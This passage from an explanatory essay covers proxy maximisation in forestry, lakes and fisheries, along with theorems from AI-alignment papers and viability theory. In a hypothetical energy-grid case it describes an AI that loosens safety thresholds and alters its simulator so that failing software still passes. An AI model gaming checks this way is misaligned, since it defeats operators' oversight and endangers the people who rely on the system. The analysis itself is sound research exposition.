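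Early success makes this harder to stop. Holling and Meffe describe agencies that lose sight of their original purpose, cut research and monitoring, and concentrate on making their control more efficient. Meanwhile, people invest as though the steady supply will continue. German forestry shows how long the effects of such investment can last. Germany began converting state forests back to native mixtures in the 1960s. Bundeswaldinventur's *Quo vadis spruce* describes further conversion, with public funding, after storms in the early 1990s flattened large areas of spruce. It adds that spruce is still the main source of value in the forestry and timber industry. According to Riedel, most German conifer sawmills are set up for trunks 20 to 40 centimetres thick, although a growing share of the wood is in thicker trees.

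Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" of keeping the critical types and ranges of natural variation. It is hard to know which are critical. Some variation, such as cholera outbreaks in a city, is simply harmful and should not be restored for the sake of resilience. Cox accepts that some of the control in these cases is unavoidable or even desirable. He also warns that researchers have stated the theory too inconsistently to test it reliably. The theory is best treated as a plausible mechanism with good examples, because nobody has established how often it operates.

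Holling and Meffe's argument counts against rigid targets as well as maximisation. A manager who held a lake at exactly the same level every year would also suppress variation. The argument therefore supports setting limits wide enough to let a system fluctuate.

### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a mathematical model to examine whether the damage was bad luck, which historical cases can't show. In the model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A designer gives an AI a proxy measure that rises with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one. The AI then keeps increasing its score on that proxy for as long as it can.

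Their first theorem is that, if this process settles, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an ignored attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could raise the score by moving some resources from it to an attribute in the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

Suppose a manager has 12 units of land to divide between timber, birds and soil recovery, and the total value is the sum of the square roots of the three areas. Each extra unit of land for a purpose therefore adds less value than the last. An equal split is best, with a total value of √4 + √4 + √4 = 6. Now suppose the manager starts with very little timber and tells an AI to increase it.

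| Timber | Birds | Soil | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.69 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6.00 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 5.66 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 3.46 |

More timber helps at first because timber was scarce. By 8 units the gain is gone, and at 12 the total is little more than half of what it could have been. The manager's instruction was reasonable at first but became harmful without any change in its wording. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall in an invented recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and optimising any pair eventually left people worse off than at the start.

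The loss in the land example is limited, because the birds' land can't fall below zero and the total is still finite when it gets there. By a second theorem, the loss is unlimited when, loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or arbitrarily bad, and at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough. Replacing the square roots with base-2 logarithms gives an example. An equal split is still worth 6, since log₂ 4 is 2, but each halving of the birds' land now subtracts one point, however little is left. If birds and soil have 1/1024 of a unit each, the total is about −16, and it keeps falling as the AI takes what remains. This would be the better model if losing the last few birds mattered far more than losing the first few.

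The model leaves out the way some attributes of a forest support others. Suppose timber output equals √(timber land × soil land). An AI that maximises output will give 6 units to each and none to birds. It looks after the soil because timber output depends on it. An AI can therefore protect something its proxy omits, provided that it knows about the connection and looks far enough ahead. German foresters in the 1850s also wanted timber, but they did not understand the soil well enough, and charging interest on their capital made distant losses count for little.

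Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to make the AI leave every ignored attribute as it found it. This prevents the damage, but in the land example it would also prevent any increase in timber, because all the land is already in use. Protecting many attributes is also hard when nobody has listed them.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At the start of the land example, giving timber one more unit adds about 0.41 and taking that unit from birds subtracts about 0.22, so the manager should pursue timber until all three have 4 units. Changing the proxy works in the model if the AI wastes nothing, if people can still change its instructions, and if it changes the world slowly enough for them to react. The last condition is hard to meet for the lake among farms, where phosphorus can build up for decades before anyone sees the effect. Combining the two remedies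 lets people reach the best possible outcome in the model, but they have to know at every step which attributes matter most and least.

### Why interacting parts are harder to describe

Parts whose values add up are fairly easy to describe, because a designer needs only one description for each, or 20 for 20 parts. But if the value of one part depends on another, as the value of a newspaper rack depends on a nearby traffic light, the designer also has to consider the 190 possible pairs. If any group of parts might matter together, there are 1,048,575 groups to consider.

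Most of those groups will make no difference, so the true description may be much shorter, but it is hard to find out which groups matter. Few people would have guessed, for example, that a calculation about spruce needed to include beech leaves.

Heylighen makes a similar point about everyday choices. Someone who buys a product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and sustainability, and may think of more criteria the longer they consider it. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, it would be hard to say exactly how elegant or safe the product is, and harder still to weigh the criteria against one another. It may not even be possible to combine them into a single score.

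### How much a safe objective has to contain

Marklund and colleagues ask how many bits of information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable AI can safely maximise it. (One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.) They consider objectives that score outcomes and ignore how the AI brought them about. In their energy-grid example, an AI scores well if there are few power cuts and the software passes its simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many possible tricks to forbid in advance.

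The main theorem gives a lower bound:

bits needed ≥ (1/p) × D

D is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, so it is large when safe outcomes are rare among all possible outcomes. The other factor depends on p. Each outcome has some chance of being one that a capable AI could bring about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable, so the objective must in effect contain a long list of safe alternatives. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of being attainable, the AI will need to go through about 100 to find one it can reach.

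Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy case in which outcomes are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, 1 in 1,000 of them is safe, and 1 in 100 is attainable. Each outcome gets a random label from 1 to 100, and then one label is drawn. The AI can reach only the outcomes with that label, and it chooses the one its objective ranks highest. The designer has to write the objective before the draw, so the top-ranked outcome under nearly every label needs to be safe.

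The exact formula for D compares v, the performance that counts as safe, with q, the performance expected from maximising an arbitrary objective:

D = v × log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) × log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

(In the general theorem, q also includes an allowance for how much that performance varies.) If the designer wants a safe outcome 90% of the time, v is 0.9 and q is 0.001, so D is about 8.5 bits. The whole objective needs at least 850 bits.

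Random action can still be quite safe in the toy case, as it was for the energy grid. Marklund and colleagues assume that a randomly chosen policy is more likely to be safe than a randomly chosen outcome, and the policy's chance of being safe could be as high as 95%. They have in mind something like an untrained robot, which would probably fall over, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit that goal.

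The theorem's practical importance depends on how large the two factors are, since 850 bits is only about the length of a short text message. For the energy grid, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. No designer could supply that much. But with less extreme guesses, where q and p are both one in a million and the safe level of performance is 0.5, the bound would be about 9 million bits, or roughly a megabyte, which is less than many phone photographs. The theorem establishes how the factors combine, but not how large they are for a real grid or lake.

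It also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other. This is clearly false for lakes. If people like a lake where they can see 3 metres down, they will almost certainly like one where they can see 3.1 metres down. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, which sorts outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but the values of different groups are still independent.

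Grouping could help a great deal or not at all. Suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. If those chances are independent, the probability that the AI can reach at least one outcome is about 63%, and 1/p falls from 1,000 to about 1.6. If either all of the outcomes are attainable or none are, the probability stays at 1 in 1,000 and grouping doesn't help. Marklund and colleagues argue for something close to the second case, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable under similar conditions. Their argument is reasonable for outcomes that differ only in small details, but less convincing for a broad group such as "the lake stays clear", which a manager could bring about in many different ways.

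People's values also have patterns that run across groups. Someone who knows that people want clean drinking water can judge thousands of different futures for the lake, many of which have little else in common. The proof assumes, too, that what is attainable carries no information about what people want. But people have been shaping forests and streets for centuries, and what they chose to keep is some evidence of what they value. Both points suggest that the real requirement is smaller than the theorem implies, though nobody has shown that it is small enough. (The theorem is about maximisers, and whether it also applies to an AI whose goal is to stay within limits is a separate question.)

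Even a poor objective can be useful if the AI doesn't push it too far. Marklund and colleagues study an AI that balances getting a high score against staying close to a harmless starting policy. A number, λ, sets how much weight the score gets. As λ increases, the AI goes from barely departing from the starting policy to nearly maximising the score. They prove that, however few bits of information the designer can supply, some objective and some value of λ give a better result than the best policy chosen without any information. This requires only that some of the possible starting policies are sometimes better than others. Similarly, in the land example, telling the AI to increase timber was good advice up to 4 units.

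AI developers already do something similar when they keep a language model close to an earlier version of itself during training, or stop the training early. But the theorem proves only that a good setting exists. It doesn't provide a way to find that setting, and the improvement might be tiny.

### Whether language models already know what people value

Heylighen agrees that nobody can write down everything people value, but thinks that language models avoid the problem. People act on most of their values without noticing, so they couldn't list them for a programmer. But human writing reflects those values, and language models learn from so much of it that they absorb many of them along with the facts. Writing about lakes, for example, includes complaints about green water, arguments over farm subsidies and memories of learning to swim. Heylighen adds that language models have no drive of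 their own to survive or dominate, because their goals come from the people who use them.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem covers learned objectives as well as written ones. One common way to learn an objective is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose between pairs of outputs, a neural network learns to predict their choices, and its predictions become the reward that the AI is trained to maximise. These predictions are still a proxy for what people want, and the network still needs enough information to make them accurate. A choice between two outputs supplies at most one bit, so even the toy case would need at least 850 choices, and the megabyte example would need about 9 million.

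This doesn't refute Heylighen, because the models also learn from text, which might supply much of the missing information. Whether it supplies enough depends on the size of the bound, which is uncertain. The limited scope of the theorem also helps his case. The theorem applies to an AI that maximises a score for outcomes, but not to one trained only to imitate what people do. Marklund and colleagues leave open how far it applies to a typical language model, which stops learning before people use it and may not be maximising anything.

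Heylighen's argument is therefore stronger for some uses of a language model than for others. Suppose a forest manager asks a model to compare five plans drawn up by experienced foresters. What the model has learned about soil, birds and local people is likely to help, and even its worst choice would be a plan that some forester thought sensible. But if another AI searches millions of plans for the one the model rates highest, it is maximising a proxy, and the winning plan may be rated highest because of the model's mistakes. Heylighen himself says that the real challenge is getting language models to apply the values they have learned.

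## Maximising, sustaining and staying safe compared in one small model

In the German plantations, the harm came largely from what the foresters' measure left out. But even a measure that leaves out nothing may not prevent harm if it is maximised. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) models a simple system with a tipping point, where the reward is assumed to be exactly what the manager cares about. In this model, maximising the reward can still favour a policy that sooner or later causes a collapse.

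### A lake with two states

The lake among farms fits this abstract model well. The lake is either clear (the prosperous state) or murky (the degraded state), and each year the manager allows either light or heavy use of fertiliser. Light use keeps a clear lake clear and earns a modest reward, r_l. Under heavy use, a clear lake has a probability δ of turning murky each year. The reward for that year is zero if it turns murky and r_h, which is higher than r_l, if it stays clear. A murky lake earns nothing. It has a probability ρ of recovering each year under light use, and never recovers under heavy use.

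Suppose that r_h is 1, r_l is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.2. Heavy use of a murky lake earns nothing and prevents recovery, so only two policies are worth comparing. The risky policy is heavy use while the lake is clear and light use while it is murky. Under this policy, clear spells last ten years on average and murky spells five, so the lake is murky a third of the time. The cautious policy is light use in both states.

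Barfuss and colleagues score each policy by its value, which is the expected result of this sum:

(1 − γ) × (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

Here r₀ is this year's reward, r₁ is next year's, and γ is the discount factor. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the sum into a weighted average, so a steady reward of 0.5 a year is worth 0.5 at any discount factor. The value also depends on whether the lake starts clear or murky.

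They then define three tests that a policy can pass or fail:

- **Optimal:** from every state, the policy's value is at least as high as that of any other policy.
- **Sustainable:** every state that the policy eventually visits is acceptable, which means that its value under that policy is at least r_min, a minimum that people choose.
- **Safe:** every state that the policy eventually visits lies in the "safe operating space", a set of favourable states bounded by thresholds.

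The sustainability test adapts the Brundtland Commission's 1987 idea of meeting present needs while keeping the ability to meet future ones. In this model the safe operating space contains only the clear lake. If a manager inherits a murky lake, the cautious policy will in time make it clear and keep it clear. The murky years at the start don't count against the policy because of the word "eventually" in the test.

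### Working out the values

The value of the risky policy from each state is:

clear: r_h × (1 − δ) × (1 − (1 − ρ)γ) / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

murky: r_h × (1 − δ) × ργ / (1 − (1 − δ − ρ)γ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, the clear lake is worth 0.9 × 0.28/0.37, or about 0.68, and the murky lake 0.9 × 0.18/0.37, or about 0.44. The cautious policy is worth r_l from a clear lake and less from a murky one, because the manager has to wait for the lake to recover. The results below use a minimum acceptable value of 0.3.

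| Discount factor | Policy | Value if clear | Value if murky | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Risky | 0.68 | 0.44 | Optimal, sustainable |
| 0.9 | Cautious | 0.50 | 0.32 | Sustainable, safe |
| 0.5 | Risky | 0.83 | 0.14 | Optimal |
| 0.5 | Cautious | 0.50 | 0.08 | Sustainable, safe |

The risky policy has the same effect on the lake at both discount factors. But a short-sighted manager places a higher value on the clear lake, because its collapse is probably some years away, and a lower value on the murky lake, because its recovery is probably some years away too. The murky lake's value then falls below the minimum, so the policy no longer counts as sustainable.

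This makes the sustainability test rather easy for far-sighted managers to pass. At a discount factor of 0.9, the risky policy passes even though the lake earns nothing for five years at a time, because the value of a murky lake includes the good years after it recovers. Barfuss and colleagues acknowledge that their definition resembles weak sustainability, the view that gains of one kind can make up for losses of another. People who need the lake for drinking water this year might reasonably want a stricter test.

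Critics of economic optimisation often blame discounting, but removing it doesn't settle the matter. With a discount factor of 1, a policy's value is its average reward over the long run. The risky policy earns 0.6 and the cautious one 0.5, so risking collapse is still optimal. Barfuss (2025), in *Sequential Decisions*, derives the general condition. When r_h is 1 and the manager doesn't discount, the risky policy is optimal if

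δ < ρ(1 − r_l) / (ρ + r_l)

In the lake example, this means a collapse probability below about 0.14. At a discount factor of 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.19. If the lake could never recover, ρ would be zero. The limit without discounting would then also be zero, so a manager who didn't discount would always choose caution. A patient maximiser therefore protects the lake from permanent damage but may accept damage that heals.

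Barfuss and colleagues report that conflicts between all three tests remain without discounting. However, the conflict between maximising and sustainability is much weaker. Every state a policy keeps returning to has the same value, so if the policy with the highest value falls short of the minimum, every other policy does too. Without discounting, a maximiser therefore never chooses an unsustainable policy over a sustainable one, but the conflict with safety remains.

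### All eight combinations

A policy can pass or fail each of the three tests, which gives eight possible combinations. Barfuss and colleagues found that all eight occur. In the lake example, with the discount factor at 0.9, two collapse probabilities and two minimum values are enough to produce all eight.

| Collapse probability | Minimum value | Risky policy | Cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
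| 0.1 | 0.3 | Optimal, sustainable | Sustainable, safe |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | Sustainable | Optimal, sustainable, safe |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | Optimal | Safe |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | None | Optimal, safe |

With a minimum of 0.7, the cautious policy keeps the lake clear forever but doesn't meet people's needs, because it earns only 0.5 a year. The risky policy fails too, with a value of 0.68 at best. In this model, a policy that is both safe and sustainable exists only if r_l is at least r_min. If r_l is lower, a steward can reduce the minimum, accept some risk, or look for a way to earn more from a clear lake, such as crops that need less fertiliser.

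Similar conflicts arise in climate policy. Donges points out in the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Better be safe than sorry* (2018) that "safe" is not always "best", because ending fossil fuel use too abruptly could raise energy and food prices and slow poverty reduction. For this reason, other researchers have extended the safe operating space to a "safe and just" one, which adds social indicators such as the number of people in extreme poverty.

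Barfuss and colleagues suggest combining the rules by maximising reward only among policies that are safe and sustainable. In the top row of the table, this selects the cautious policy, which gives up 0.18 in value from a clear lake. In the bottom two rows, it selects no policy because none is both safe and sustainable.

To see how often the tests conflict, they varied all five parameters (the two probabilities, the discount factor, and r_l and r_min as shares of r_h) evenly between 0 and 1. In about 45% of this space, a policy either passed all three tests or failed all three. The most common conflict was a risky policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe.

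These percentages describe the model, not real lakes or fisheries. The parameters were sampled evenly, so a 90% yearly chance of collapse was as likely to be drawn as a 1% chance. The sampling alone explains why about a quarter of the cases were both safe and sustainable, because half the cases used the cautious policy and a random r_l exceeds a random r_min half the time.

### Climate, fisheries and farming

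Barfuss and colleagues also placed three real systems in the model. They treated each step as one year and converted typical timescales into probabilities. A system that lasts N years on average before it changes state has a 1/(N + 1) probability of changing each year. They considered discount factors from 0.95 to 0.99 and a range of rewards and minimum values.

For the climate, they assumed that a collapse under business as usual would take 30 to 50 years and that recovery would be almost impossible, because human disturbance of the climate lasts for millennia. If the collapse would take about 20 years or less, all three rules favour caution. If it would take 50 years or more, a maximiser is likely to choose the risky policy, which is then neither sustainable nor safe. The climate may therefore lie near the boundary between these cases. In the model's formulas, a slower collapse makes a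 maximiser less careful. If there is no recovery and r_l is half of r_h, caution is optimal for a 20-year collapse when the discount factor is above 0.95, but for a 50-year collapse only when it is above 0.98.

The result for farming is clearer. If land takes about 100 years to degrade, an estimate based on the wheatbelt of western Australia, and about 300 years to recover, the risky policy is very likely to be optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. If r_l is half of r_h, a manager who didn't discount at all would choose caution, but a discount factor of 0.99 is already low enough to make the risky policy optimal.

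Fisheries don't fall clearly into any category. Barfuss and colleagues assumed that a fishery takes 20 years to collapse, roughly as long as cod stayed plentiful in the Baltic Sea after 1970, and 50 years to recover. With those timescales, the optimal policy depends on the other parameters. They add that fishers couldn't accept conditions after a collapse and would have to leave, because they couldn't wait for the fish to return.

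These placements are rough. The paper acknowledges that treating the whole climate as one tipping element is a huge simplification, and it offers the comparison only as a qualitative guide.

### How far the result depends on the model

The risky policy can never be safe in this model, by definition, because Barfuss and colleagues deliberately assume no tolerance of risk. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of collapse fails the test just as a one-in-two chance does. Real boundaries also involve a choice about how much risk to accept. If people accepted a murky lake in up to 5% of years, and ρ were still 0.2, the risky policy would count as safe whenever δ was about 0.01 or less.

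It also matters that the manager gives up nothing while the lake recovers, because a murky lake earns nothing under either kind of use. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (Ted To, 2025) models a resource, such as a fish stock, that reproduces more slowly below a tipping point but still supports some harvest. Restoring the stock means giving up part of the catch for a while. A maximiser does this if the stock is only a little below the tipping point. If the stock is far below it and the difference in reproduction is large, recovery takes too long to be worthwhile, and the optimal policy leaves the stock depleted for good.

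Maximising can also favour caution. In a 2011 model by Polasky and colleagues, one of the earlier models that To reviews, the risk of slower reproduction always makes the optimal harvest smaller. In later models the optimal harvest may instead be larger if the planner doesn't much mind large swings in the catch. The two-state model therefore shows that a maximiser with the right measure can favour risking collapse, but not that maximisers usually do.

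The model has one manager, but around a real lake each farmer profits from their own fertiliser and shares the damage with everyone else. *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar system with several agents, who can each cooperate or defect. It finds that concern for the future can be enough to make cooperation each agent's best choice if the collapse is distant and severe enough. Under other conditions, even strong concern is not enough.

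Barfuss (2024), in *Dynamic Interactions*, works through a version with two agents. Cooperation earns each of them 1 a year, and if both defect, the yearly chance of collapse is 2%, with almost no chance of recovery. At a discount factor of 0.99, the formulas give two thresholds for the yearly harm a collapse does to each agent. Below about 1, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Between about 1 and 5.9, cooperating is better only if the other agent cooperates too, and above 5.9 it is always better. Barfuss's dissertation, *Learning dynamics and decision paradigms in social-ecological dilemmas*, concludes that agents who learn to maximise reward will stop cooperating if they don't believe a collapse is likely and severe.

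Finally, the manager always knows the state of the lake and every probability. In the simulations in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty using deterministic reinforcement learning* (Barfuss and Mann, 2021), imperfect observation sometimes helped an agent learn to harvest better, but in other settings it led to catastrophic cycles. Wrong probabilities are a more direct problem for a maximiser. With a discount factor of 0.9, a maximising manager who estimates the yearly chance of collapse at 0.1 will choose the risky policy. If the true figure is 0.25, that policy is worth only 0.42 starting from a clear lake, less than the cautious policy's 0.5. Barfuss warns that parameters this uncertain are likely to lead to "an optimal policy for a wrong model".

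The cautious policy is worth 0.5 when the lake starts clear, whatever the chance of collapse under heavy use, so a manager can adopt it without estimating that chance. But the manager still needs to know how much fertiliser counts as light use, which is difficult if nobody knows where the lake's threshold is.

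## Keeping a system within limits: viability theory

In the two-state lake, the cautious manager had one safe option that always worked. Most managers choose from a range of actions and must respect several limits at once. An action that keeps the system within every limit this year can make it impossible to stay within them a few years later. Viability theory, which the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in a 1991 book, is a way to work out which starting states allow a system to stay within its limits for ever, and which actions will keep it there.

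### Aubin's framework

Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, present the framework for time that passes in steps, such as years. It starts with the dynamics, a rule that gives next year's state from this year's state and the manager's action. For a fishery with a stock of B units and a catch of h, the rule might be

next year's stock = B + 0.5B(1 − B/100) − h

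which is Schaefer's growth model with a growth rate of 0.5 and a carrying capacity of 100. The framework also needs the set of controls, meaning the actions open to the manager. Here the manager can choose any catch up to the whole stock.

People then choose the acceptable set by putting limits on the state, the action or both. Suppose they want at least 10 units of fish in the water, and the crews need to catch at least 8 units a year.

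The viability kernel contains every state from which some sequence of actions keeps the system acceptable forever. It usually leaves out some states that are acceptable today. For each state in the kernel, the viable controls are the actions that meet the limits now and keep the system in the kernel. A manager who always picks a viable control never breaks a limit, and can choose among the viable controls on any other grounds.

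An algorithm can find the kernel by starting with every acceptable state and removing each one from which every permitted action leads out of the set. These removals may leave other states with no permitted action that stays within the set, so the algorithm removes those too, and repeats until a round removes nothing.

### A fishery with a required catch

In the fishery, only a catch of 8 needs checking, because it leaves more fish than any other permitted catch. The first round removes every stock below about 12.5, because those stocks would fall below 10 within a year. A stock of 10, for example, grows by 4.5 and loses 8, which leaves 6.5. The second round removes stocks below 14.4, the third those below 15.7, and the tenth those below 19.4. The cut-off keeps rising towards 20 but never passes it, because a stock of 20 grows by exactly 8.

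Stocks from 10 to just under 20 therefore meet both limits today but will eventually fall below 10 if the fleet keeps taking 8 units a year. A stock of 15, for example, falls to 13.4, then 11.2, then 8.1. The fishery can last if the stock is 20 or more. Between 20 and 80, natural growth replaces at least the 8 units caught each year, and a stock above 80 shrinks until it settles at 80.

At a stock of 30, the viable catches run from 8 to 20.5. A manager who takes 20.5 leaves exactly 20 fish, and the only viable catch is then 8, every year. The stock is still in the kernel, but it can't recover while the required catch stays in place, and one bad year would push it out.

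The kernel also depends on how much people demand:

| Required catch | Smallest stock that can last |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 |
| 10.5 | 30 |
| 12 | 40 |
| 12.5 | 50 |
| More than 12.5 | None |

A catch of up to 4.5 units is sustainable at any acceptable stock level. No stock can sustain a catch above 12.5, because the stock never grows by more than that. Between these limits, whether a catch is sustainable depends on the size of the stock. A stock of 45 units can sustain a catch of 12, for example, but a stock of 35 would collapse.

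A manager doesn't need to know the whole kernel, only a set of acceptable states that the manager can always stay inside, such as stocks between 40 and 80. This is cautious, because the set may leave out some safe states. Stopping the removal too early can leave unsafe states in. After ten rounds, for example, a stock of 19.5 is still wrongly counted as safe.

### Hake and anchovy off Peru

Ocaña Anaya and colleagues applied the method to Peruvian anchovy and the hake that eat them. In their model, crowding, hake and fishing all reduce the next year's anchovy, and the hake stock grows faster when anchovy are plentiful. They fitted the model's five parameters to yearly stock estimates from 1971 to 1981. They required stocks of at least 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake, and yearly catches of at least 2 million tonnes of anchovy and 5,000 tonnes of hake.

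With two species, the removal could take many rounds, but they prove that it often stops after one. This happens when neither stock would shrink if both were at their minimum and the fleets took only the minimum catches. If one year at the minimum catches would leave both stocks above their minimum, the manager can fish each stock down to exactly its minimum that year and then hold it there. Nobody would recommend this, but it proves that a viable course exists. The proof extends to more species if fishers can harvest each one separately.

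The resulting kernel has an upper limit on hake, although none was specified. With 7 million tonnes of anchovy, Ocaña Anaya and colleagues' formula allows at most about 600,000 tonnes of hake, and with 10 million tonnes it allows about 830,000. More hake than that would eat enough anchovy to push the anchovy stock below its lower limit within a year, even at the minimum catch.

Of the 11 years, only 1971 was in the kernel. In every later year, the stocks were outside the limits. According to the model, good management from 1971 onward could have sustained catches of 5.4 million tonnes of anchovy and 56,800 tonnes of hake indefinitely. Those figures are close to the catches Peru set for 2006 (4.25 million and 55,000 tonnes).

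That agreement is encouraging, but 11 years of data is little for estimating five parameters, and the model leaves out the seabirds, seals and mackerel that also eat anchovy. More seriously, it has no term for ocean conditions, and a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific, arrived in 1972. The study therefore shows that the limits were compatible with one another in a model of ordinary years, but not that restrained fishing would have saved the anchovy in 1972.

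### A lake whose users disagree

The lake among farms has a complication that the fishery lacks, because farmers can't change their practices overnight. In Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, the state therefore has two parts: P, the phosphorus in the water, and L, the amount that flows in each year. The manager controls only how fast L rises or falls. The phosphorus in the water changes at the rate

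L − bP + r × P^q / (m^q + P^q)

The term bP is the phosphorus that flows out or sinks into the sediment. The last term is the phosphorus that the sediment releases back into the water. This release is small while P is low, climbs steeply around P = m, and levels off at r. The limits are a maximum for P, which keeps the water clear, and a minimum for L, below which farming loses money.

Some lakes with clear water and profitable farms are already outside the viability kernel, the set of states from which a manager can keep the lake within limits. So much phosphorus is flowing into them that even the fastest permitted cut would come too late. At the edge of the kernel, the only viable action is to cut phosphorus inputs as fast as possible. Martin found that the kernel grows if the manager can make faster cuts. If the manager can barely change the inputs, the kernel shrinks to the states that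 would stay acceptable with inputs frozen.

All of this assumes everyone accepts the same equations. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2021) considers a mayor and a farmers' representative who agree on the limits but not on how quickly the lake loses and recycles phosphorus. Each has their own viability kernel, and the obvious compromise is to stay where the two overlap.

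This can fail even when both parties think the starting point is safe and agree on what to do. Suppose the lake is on the edge of the mayor's kernel and well inside the farmers'. The mayor insists on the fastest possible cut, and the farmers can accept that. But by the mayor's equations, even this cut carries the lake along the edge of the mayor's kernel and out of the farmers'. The mayor then expects the lake to reach a state that the farmers consider hopeless, so they have no shared plan that keeps it where both think it can last.

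The remedy is a guaranteed kernel, also called a robust kernel. The manager treats every value between the two estimates of a parameter as possible, rather than choosing one estimate. A state belongs to the guaranteed kernel only if some policy keeps the lake within its limits whichever of these values holds, even if the value changes over time. Alvarez and colleagues prove that everyone can accept this kernel without changing their minds about the lake. However, it may be smaller than necessary, because it also allows for combinations of values that nobody believes in.

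They tried this on Lake Bourget in France, which received about 300 tonnes of phosphorus a year in 1974 and has since largely recovered. They invented a committee of four members who disagreed about the lake's losses and about how the mud releases phosphorus. The farms had to be able to release at least 25 tonnes a year, and phosphorus in the water had to stay below about 25 micrograms per litre. A guaranteed kernel existed under these limits, and still existed when they tightened the water limit to 15 micrograms. But when they also let m lie anywhere between 26 and 27 micrograms, rather than fixing it at 26.9, no guaranteed state was left. The committee and its limits are hypothetical, so this isn't advice about Lake Bourget, but it shows that a little extra uncertainty can empty a kernel when the limits are tight.

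### Bad years and acceptable risks

The same approach works when the weather is unpredictable. If the fishery's growth rate could be anything from 0.4 to 0.5 in any year, the smallest stock that is certain to last rises from 20 to about 27.6. If the rate could drop to 0.3, no stock would be certain to last, because growth would peak at 7.5 units, short of the required 8.

*On the Set of Robust Sustainable Thresholds for Uncertain Control Systems* (Gajardo, Hermosilla and Picarelli, 2021) defines robustness more strictly. It requires a single sequence of actions, fixed in advance, that keeps the system within its limits in every scenario over a set number of years. Alvarez and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy and closer to what managers do, because it lets the manager respond to the lake's current state.

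Demanding safety in every scenario can rule out everything. The alternative is a stochastic kernel, which contains the states from which some course of action respects all the limits with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. This requires an end date. A fishery with a 1% risk of breaking a limit each year has a 61% chance of staying within its limits for 50 years and a 37% chance for 100. Over an unlimited period, its chance is zero. People who choose the probabilistic version have to decide how much risk to accept and for how long, because neither can be derived mathematically.

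It can also help to treat ordinary variation and disasters separately. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience to uncertain dynamics* (2013) distinguishes rare, strong shocks to lakes from weaker everyday uncertainty. A manager might then require the lake to stay within its limits in ordinary years and plan for its recovery after a disaster.

### Getting back inside

A system can sometimes recover from a state outside the kernel. The stock of 15 is doomed only while the fleet takes at least 8 units a year. If the crews accept 1.4 units for a single year, they lose about 6.6 units of catch, but the stock reaches 20 and they can return to 8. If they spread the cut over two years, they take about 4.2 units each year and lose more in total, 7.5 units, because a small stock grows slowly.

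Martin measures the harm done before the system is back within its limits in two ways. The first measure is the time the lake spends above its phosphorus limit, assuming inputs can never fall below the farmers' minimum. The best policy is then to cut inputs to that minimum as fast as possible and hold them there. For the second, farmers can lose money for a while, and Martin adds their losses to the harm to the lake, with a weight for each. The best policy is then to cut inputs below the farmers' minimum, so that the lake recovers sooner, and raise them again afterwards. The cut should be deeper if the harm to the lake is given more weight.

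Under all the measures, the cost is zero inside the kernel and infinite if the lake can't recover by a chosen deadline. Whether the lake can recover depends heavily on b, the rate at which it loses phosphorus. In Martin's examples, a lake with b = 0.8 recovers from every starting point shown, as long as inputs fall far enough. When b is 0.4, many starting points lead to a murky lake that never clears.

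Martin then defines resilience as 1 divided by the cost of recovering from the worst disturbance that people expect. If that disturbance leaves the lake in its kernel, resilience is infinite, and if it leaves the lake beyond recovery, resilience is zero. This measures the cost of recovering from a given disturbance, whereas Holling asked how large a disturbance the system can absorb. But Martin's definition requires people to say which property they want to preserve, so a steward couldn't count a murky lake's persistence as a success. It ignores the cost of staying inside the kernel, though, which could be large.

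### States that need constant management

Two systems can both be in their kernels and differ greatly in what happens when the manager stops work. Heitzig, Kittel and colleagues (2016), in *Topology of sustainable management of dynamical systems with desirable states*, classify states by how much management they need. They separate the default dynamics, which is what the system does if left alone, from the changes that a manager can make to it. They then divide the kernel into four regions and name them after parts of a river system. (A "lake" in this scheme has nothing to do with real lakes.)

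| Region | How the system stays acceptable | Route to a shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter | Without management | Already there |
| Glade | With management, at least until it reaches a shelter | Through acceptable states |
| "Lake" | With repeated management | Only through unacceptable states |
| Backwater | With repeated management | None |

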